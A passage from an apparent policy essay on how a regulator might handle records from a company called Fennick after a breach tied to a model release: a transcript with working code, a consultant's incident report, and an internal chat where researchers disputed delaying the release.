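The transcript needs the least legal protection, since no design gives Fennick a good reason to withhold it. But because it contains working code, it needs the most technical care and should not be stored on an ordinary government server.

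A neutral reviewer would help most with the consultant's report. Under ordinary privilege, the two sides would argue about why Fennick commissioned it, and the regulator might wait months to learn how the attack happened. A reviewer could release the factual account first and take longer over the passages on Fennick's liability. This would not suit every report, since facts and advice can be hard to separate, but an account of how an intruder got into a network can usually be separated from an opinion on who is liable.

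The chat is the hardest record to deal with. If a regulator could use it freely, Fennick's managers might tell researchers to have such arguments aloud, and the next disagreement about a release would go unrecorded. If the law kept the chat from the regulator, it might never learn that anyone at Fennick had wanted to wait. Letting the regulator read it while protecting the four researchers from punishment would largely avoid both problems. Fennick would remain answerable for releasing the model, and its best defence would be an explanation, written at the time, of why it overruled the researcher who wanted a delay.
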